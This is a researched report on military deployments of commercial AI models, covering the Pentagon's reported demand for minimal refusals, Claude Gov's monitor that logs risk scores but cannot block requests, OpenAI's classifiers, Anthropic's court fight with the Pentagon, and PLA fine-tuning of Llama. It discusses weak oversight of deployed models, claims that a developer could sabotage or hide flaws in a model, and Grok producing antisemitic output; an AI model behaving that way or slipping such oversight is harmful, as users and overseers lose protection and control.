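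The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, then suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the signed contract. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said the phrase did not appear in any contract with OpenAI then in force. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) carried his statement in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).

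OpenAI could still be right, because a draft can have the same number as the final amendment, and an agency sorting hundreds of pages can release the wrong file. Bliss's statement is limited support, because a clause absent from today's contracts could have been in an earlier one. Publishing the signed amendment with this passage unredacted would settle the dispute, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have done so by early December 2026.

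Evans said the department had proposed the wording, so the Pentagon wanted it even if OpenAI's account is correct. A military has ordinary reasons to make such a request. Developers train commercial models to be cautious with unknown users, and a model that declines to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal unit.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had a similar problem in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the solution.

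But asking for as few refusals as possible goes further than removing those that obstruct legitimate work. If the Pentagon's phrase is read literally, a model's refusal to help with an unlawful order would be a defect. How much this matters depends on the other safeguards around the model, which can be weaker in a military version than in the commercial one.

### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

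The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The District Court's ruling of 27 August 2026 describes it in unusual detail, in a section of facts that neither side disputed except where the court noted otherwise.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate software checks for harmful activity while people use the model, and can sometimes intervene. Customers must also accept a usage policy.

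Claude Gov has much weaker monitoring. Its software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. Anthropic cannot read the scores and would not receive an alert even if a prompt got the highest possible score.

The usage policy is also looser. As of January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In June 2024, Anthropic had kept its restrictions on malicious cyber operations even for selected agencies. The two descriptions may be compatible if Anthropic did not regard an authorised government operation as malicious.

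Two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, remained throughout. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. It also had no hidden way into the model after deployment. The government had at first cited such access as a security risk but later dropped the argument.

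Anthropic had a legal interest in showing that it had little control, because the government had portrayed it as a possible saboteur. But the government's lawyers, who had strong reason to dispute Anthropic's claim, accepted that it lacked such access. The court's account is therefore more reliable than a company's description of its own product.

Anthropic could not see for itself how Claude Gov was used, so it depended on others to report misuse, as Meta did with Llama. Claude Gov might still refuse a request that conflicted with its training, but a refusal inside a classified network does not alert the developer to the request.

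### What is known of the other military versions

OpenAI claims to have more control over its model on classified networks. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the company plans to use "classifiers", smaller models that monitor the main one and may block particular actions. Some of its employees will have security clearances so they can check on the systems. OpenAI also says it is not supplying "guardrails off" models, or models without safety training.

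If OpenAI's safeguards work as the company describes, they can stop an action and give its staff some view of what is happening, neither of which Claude Gov's monitor can do. That view would be incomplete, because a classifier can analyze the text that passes through a model but not what the reader intends to do with it.

OpenAI's statement about safety training also leaves the dispute over refusals unresolved, because a developer could keep most of a model's safety training and still adjust the model to refuse military users less often.

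SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's contract allows its models to operate only in "cloud networks", which excludes "edge" devices such as a computer on board a drone. This makes it harder to use the models in a weapon that must operate without a connection, but it does not by itself stop software in a data centre from sending instructions to a connected weapon.

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the surveillance terms within days of announcing the classified deal. The original contract referred only to "private information", which left room for the Pentagon to analyse personal data bought from commercial brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published part of the early March amendment, which bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data.

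The amendment closed a large gap, because location records and other personal details are easy to buy. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap, because an analyst who gathers information about Americans while investigating a foreign target could argue that the surveillance was incidental.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a further change to the contract. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether this promise was part of the binding text, because OpenAI had not released the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but a few days later she told a critic that she did not feel obliged to share contract language.

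OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The technical safeguards it has described do go further than Claude Gov's. But OpenAI made this comparison while protesters and customers were criticising the deal, and most of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI itself.

Much less is public about the versions from Google and xAI. Google's 2025 award built on earlier work with the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Google planned to use its distributed cloud, which can run its services on machines at a customer's own site. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of Google employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. The letter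 was about what staff would know, so it does not establish what Google itself can monitor.

xAI introduced Grok for Government on the day of the Pentagon's announcement. The range included Grok 4, its leading model at the time, a search tool called Deep Search, and custom models for classified settings. Shortly before, an update to the public version of Grok had led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments, and in one case to call itself "MechaHitler". The incident gave the Pentagon good reason to ask whether its own version would receive the same updates as the public one, and who would test them first.

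### GenAI.mil

Most military staff are more likely to use these models through GenAI.mil, an internal website that works much like a commercial chatbot. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model available. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had adopted the platform, according to a GeekWire figure quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The figure shows wide interest but does not measure how often people used the platform or what they used it for.

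OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both had clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for computer systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Staff can therefore use the models with internal documents that they could not put into a public chatbot, but classified material requires the separate deployments on classified networks.

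Most of the tasks that officials describe are office work. ChatGPT Mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, particularly work involving many documents. Staff can chat with the model, upload files, organise material into projects and build custom versions for jobs they do repeatedly. A person familiar with OpenAI's work on the product cited filling out travel forms as an example.

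There is less public evidence of what users think. Shortly after the launch, DefenseScoop reported that users had mixed reactions and many questions. The more enthusiastic descriptions come largely from the Pentagon and its suppliers. One official told Vincent that a range of models would give "warfighters" the tools to act with confidence, but this is little evidence of whether the models answer military questions correctly.

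Even on this unclassified platform, civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Someone might use Gemini there both to shorten a travel policy and to plan the movement of ammunition.

Claude is not on the platform, although the Pentagon had planned to include it. Claude had received authorisation for Impact Level 5 in June 2025, before the Pentagon signed its prototype agreement with Anthropic, so security clearance was not the obstacle. The talks about adding it broke down over the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", and the government later ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude on its classified networks.

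## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over two limits on use

In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction. It wanted a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Within months the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and had formally labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

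Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account of the talks in her ruling of 27 August 2026. She relied on the two sides' emails, sworn declarations and the government's file.

### The memorandum of 9 January

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the Pentagon's position in these talks a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. In the heading above the instruction, he rejected "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism".

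Hegseth said in a speech that month, quoted by Tech Policy Press, that "responsible AI" at the Pentagon would now mean accurate and secure systems used within the law and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He added that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Journalists took this as a reference to Anthropic.

An "any lawful use" clause changes who sets the limits on how the military may use a model. A developer's usage policy can be stricter than the law, but under this clause the only limits are those in statutes, the Constitution and the law of war, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret them.

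### Why Anthropic kept two limits

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei mainly argued that Claude was not safe for either use.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, decides that it meets the criteria for an attack and launches the weapon. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

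Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit on surveillance: Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address".

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons depended on what the models of early 2026 could do, so it becomes weaker as models become more reliable. Its argument about gaps in the law becomes stronger as models improve, because a better model can assemble a more complete picture of someone's life from scattered records. The surveillance limit was therefore partly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and a software supplier has less special expertise in that than in how its own product fails. Anthropic's stated reasons went beyond engineering, since it also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

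Michael believed that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. In a declaration to the court, he said the company's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could describe the same offer. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a military official could reasonably dislike having to phone a company for permission during a crisis.

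A second incident increased the mistrust. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's file does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's abilities. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

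The argument also became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with *The New York Times*. News reports described both sides' positions, and Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity in their emails.

### The deadline and the orders of 27 February

Anthropic had some leverage. In February, Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reported that Claude was the only model the Pentagon had approved for classified work, although the department had negotiated a deal for xAI's Grok that week. One official had told Axios that the Pentagon needed Anthropic's models because "they are that good".

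Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

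Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to justify both threats together, because Anthropic would have to be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

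Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

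A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal housing finance regulator also cut off access or announced they would. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

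The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Both allow the government to exclude a supplier from certain purchases to reduce "supply chain risk", which is broadly the risk that somebody will tamper with a product the government depends on. Both require the official to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

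The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies to the Pentagon's national-security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed the newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in 2018. Its definition is broader because it covers acts by "any person" and includes acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

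Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under § 4713, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California. The California case challenged the § 3252 designation, the President's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

### The ruling in California

In the California case, Lin blocked the orders with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps.

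The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on commercial activity, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it. Just Security, a law and policy forum, had also concluded that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his authority under § 3252.

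The designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped this argument. Anthropic has no access to deployed copies of Claude. To alter the model, it must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before allowing it onto their systems.

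In court, the government argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left was that the Pentagon did not trust the company. Lin held that distrust was not enough to invoke Section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and he had not done so.

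Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and Lin thought it had not shown this. The two limits had been in Claude's terms for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

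At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The last main ground was due process. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice or a chance to reply. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court had required advance notice in such cases unless the government could show a specific need for urgency.

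Gellis and Masnick reported in *supply chain risk* that Lin set aside the government's actions and issued a permanent injunction. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and did not order it to buy anything from Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

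The three judges heard the case on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

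On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and the court noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The majority also thought the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

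This reasoning depends on a broad reading of § 4713. Anthropic had argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and the majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

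The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. The judges held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The Pentagon had ruled on Anthropic's request for reconsideration by early June.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's central passage on free speech. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay. The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the contract term.

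Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. In the passages CCIA quotes, she read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor would count as a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. She concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, which reverses her view, probably because a "not" was left out.

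The wording of § 4713 gives both readings some support. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the others. But "sabotage" comes first, and "otherwise manipulate" at the end could naturally mean similar acts. Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply-chain risk. Sabotage is dangerous because the buyer cannot see it in advance, so restrictions stated openly in a software licence are only a nuisance by comparison.

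Under the majority's reading, an exclusion must still be necessary for national security, but this requirement offers suppliers limited protection if judges defer to the Pentagon on what is necessary.

### How two courts reached opposite results

The two rulings do not contradict each other on the meaning of "supply chain risk" because § 3252 and § 4713 define it differently. A judge could hold both that Anthropic was not "an adversary" under § 3252 and that it was "any person" under § 4713.

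The two courts' disagreement over free speech is harder to reconcile. They drew opposite conclusions from the same few days in February. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both publicly criticized the Pentagon and gave his final refusal of its terms, so the timing cannot show which provoked the government. Michael gave both as reasons in his memorandum.

When the government has mixed motives, the result can depend on which side bears the burden of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech caused the exclusion at all.

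The courts were also judging different actions. Lin's finding of retaliation is most persuasive for the government-wide order and the ban on commercial activity, because a disagreement over autonomous weapons does not explain why a housing regulator should stop using Claude. The majority in Washington considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the Pentagon might well have wanted even if Anthropic had refused in private.

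Because only the D.C. Circuit could review the § 4713 exclusion, Lin's ruling left it in place. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic in their Pentagon work. Under Lin's ruling, it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in their other business, and the President's order to the civilian agencies is no longer in effect.

### The request for a rehearing

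On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supported the request and criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. A group of Catholic theologians and former national-security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, also urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

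On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

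### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on a sound democratic principle. Voters choose the President, Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts can enforce those laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could add its own rules about how the country fights, military policy would depend partly on the opinions of whichever companies made the best software.

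A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had also filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon.

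Anthropic's argument starts from a supplier's ordinary right to say what its product is fit for. An aircraft maker may refuse to approve a plane for a manoeuvre that could tear off its wings, even if the manoeuvre is legal. The developer has tested its model more thoroughly than anyone else, and its reputation is at stake if the model kills the wrong people. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

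The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose a supplier with fewer conditions. Neither principle required the government to do more than end the contract and buy from another supplier.

A limit that still applies once the military depends on a model is harder to judge than a refusal to sell. A refusal leaves the government free to look elsewhere, but a restriction on an installed system can constrain decisions that officials did not foresee when they bought it. This was a real concern in February 2026, when the Pentagon had no other approved model on its classified networks. However, the restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms from the beginning, and elected officials' subordinates had agreed to them.

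An "any lawful use" clause also gives the public less protection where the law is out of date. Congress could settle the question of mass surveillance by prohibiting it or authorising it under clear conditions. Until it does, either an unelected company or officials interpreting their own powers will set the limits. Anthropic's position is more convincing as a temporary answer to that problem than as a general claim that developers should decide what armed forces may do.

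### The companies that took Anthropic's place

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a message to employees that day, which The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater" and accused them of lying about it. He had an interest in criticising a rival, and he wrote the message before OpenAI changed its contract in early March.

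Those changes, which restricted domestic surveillance using commercially bought data, are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's account of the dispute. Government agencies can often buy such data legally, so the amended contract appears to prohibit some lawful uses. If so, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI to a limit close to one it had rejected from Anthropic days before.

Anthropic's last draft is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far its final position on surveillance was from OpenAI's. On autonomous weapons, OpenAI's restriction to cloud networks covers only some of the uses that Anthropic's ban covers.

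The limits, if any, that Google and SpaceX kept in their classified agreements of May 2026 are not public. Hegseth's memorandum requires an "any lawful use" provision in such contracts, so a stricter limit would have to be an exception to that provision. The companies could also try to preserve limits through how they train their models, but training does not contractually oblige a customer to observe those limits.

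### Removing Claude

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered military organisations to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days, by the beginning of September. The order also applied to private defence companies' contracts.

Replacing the model was not always simple, because contractors had built products around it. Trade associations told the District Court that their members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. One of Anthropic's partners also switched to a competitor's model for a contract with a civilian agency, the Food and Drug Administration.

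Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts about working with it. Lin's injunction in March limited the damage, and the government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the label had not hurt it.

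The government also continued to want Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the District Court, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose leadership was still defending its decision to exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

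## American models in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers have used American models without the developers' agreement, whereas the Pentagon could argue with Anthropic over terms because it was a customer. Some of the researchers downloaded and fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama models, while others trained smaller models on the outputs of closed ones. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the researchers' own papers and patents.

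### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, the Llama-based model that Reuters reported on in November 2024. Its six makers had described it that summer in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The only funding they listed was a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

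In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material. Existing language models invented too many facts for this work. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to converse and answer questions about military matters.

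ChatBIT's developers apparently used a form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites the ChatBIT paper when describing the method. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. Engineers place two thin grids of new numbers beside a layer of the model, train only those, and add their combined effect to the layer's output. If the layer is a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million of them. Two grids of 5,000 by 8 contain only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent of that. Training so few numbers lets a university laboratory adapt a model that it could not have afforded to train.

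Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) named Llama 2, as did *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. But the Chinese abstract of the researchers' paper has "LLaMA-13B", without a 2, and Reuters dated the model's release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. The researchers therefore probably used the first version, which was more than a year old when their paper appeared.

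### What the tests measured

The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot built on the same Llama model. On military questions, ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on the BLEU measure and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of the ROUGE measure. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their model gave more accurate and reliable information.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words, or sequences of words, an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference gives a ship's displacement as 7,000 tonnes, an otherwise identical answer that gives 9,000 tonnes will score almost as well as the correct one. Su and McMillan (2023), who tested a different task in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, did not use BLEU because they considered such measures outdated.

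Vicuna was also easy to beat, since it had no special training on military material. Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90%" as capable as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best. That figure appears to come from claims about Vicuna's general performance, and does not measure how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4.

The paper also included sample answers. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, according to Cheung, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The researchers chose these examples, so they illustrate the improvement without showing how large it is.

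Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments used to train most such models. Pineau had an interest in playing down the case, and the comparison is slightly unfair because ChatBIT kept what Llama had already learned from about a trillion fragments. A much smaller set of examples can change how such a model handles one subject, although it cannot turn a weak model into a strong one.

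There is no public evidence that any PLA unit used ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers did not specify whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do. The team hoped to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) said the PLA had already "deployed" a Llama-based model, but the Reuters report it relied on does not support that.

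### Other military work on Llama

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, tried Llama 2 in a simulation of electronic warfare, in which an aircraft jams enemy radar to protect itself. Llama chose the broad jamming settings, and a second program, which learned by trial and error, made the rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised the reward score, which the researchers defined to rate each choice in the simulation, by about 25 to 31 percent. The improvement may not carry over to a real radar operator who changes tactics.

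Another group, at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO, studied Llama 2 for controlling simulated troops in training exercises. The model would plan for the troops and vary their behaviour as the terrain and the enemy changed. Chinese police researchers also explored using Llama to summarise incident reports and help decide which calls to answer first.

Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that Meta's and OpenAI's models were very likely used for such work, alongside Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. It also found a patent application from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The institute could have filed the application without building the model.

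### Why Meta could not enforce its licence

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse.

Few such measures work once someone has downloaded the weights, because Meta cannot see what the user does with the copy or switch it off. The user can also pass the copy to someone else, who never sees the licence.

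Meta can enforce its licence restrictions, which Cheung calls "paper tigers", only through legal action. It would first have to discover a violation, and the public learned of ChatBIT only because its developers published a paper. Meta would then need a court able and willing to enforce an American company's licence against the Chinese military.

The licence's ban on military use mattered to companies that Meta could sue. American defence contractors had good reason to ask for permission before building on Llama, and Meta announced an exemption for them about five months after the ChatBIT paper appeared. During those months, the ban probably constrained the US military's suppliers more than it constrained the PLA.

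### How distillation works

Researchers who cannot download a closed model can still distil it by collecting its answers and training a smaller model on them. Engineers call the closed model the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student".

Suppose a navy wants a ship's computer to sort engine fault reports into three groups: stop the engine, repair in port, or ignore. The best model for the job is closed and too large to run on the ship, and the navy does not want to send real reports to a foreign company.

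The engineers write 20,000 imaginary fault reports that contain no secrets. They send each one to the teacher model several times, asking for a decision with a reason, and discard the cases that get contradictory answers. For example, given the report "Oil pressure drops as speed rises; grinding noise," the model returns "Stop the engine, because a bearing may be running dry."

They then fine-tune a small open-weight model, the student, on the remaining pairs of reports and answers. Given a report, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns the teacher's word a probability of *p*, the training software records a penalty of −ln *p*. If the teacher's word is "Stop", a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, while 0.8 gives about 0.2. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the words in all the answers. Finally, the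 engineers test the student on reports not used in training and copy it to the ship, where it runs without the teacher.

The student model learns only what the teacher's answers contain. If nobody asked the teacher about fuel leaks, the student may handle them badly. Su and McMillan point out that small models trained to imitate everything a large model does tend to fail on unfamiliar requests, but a small model can come close to a large one on a single task.

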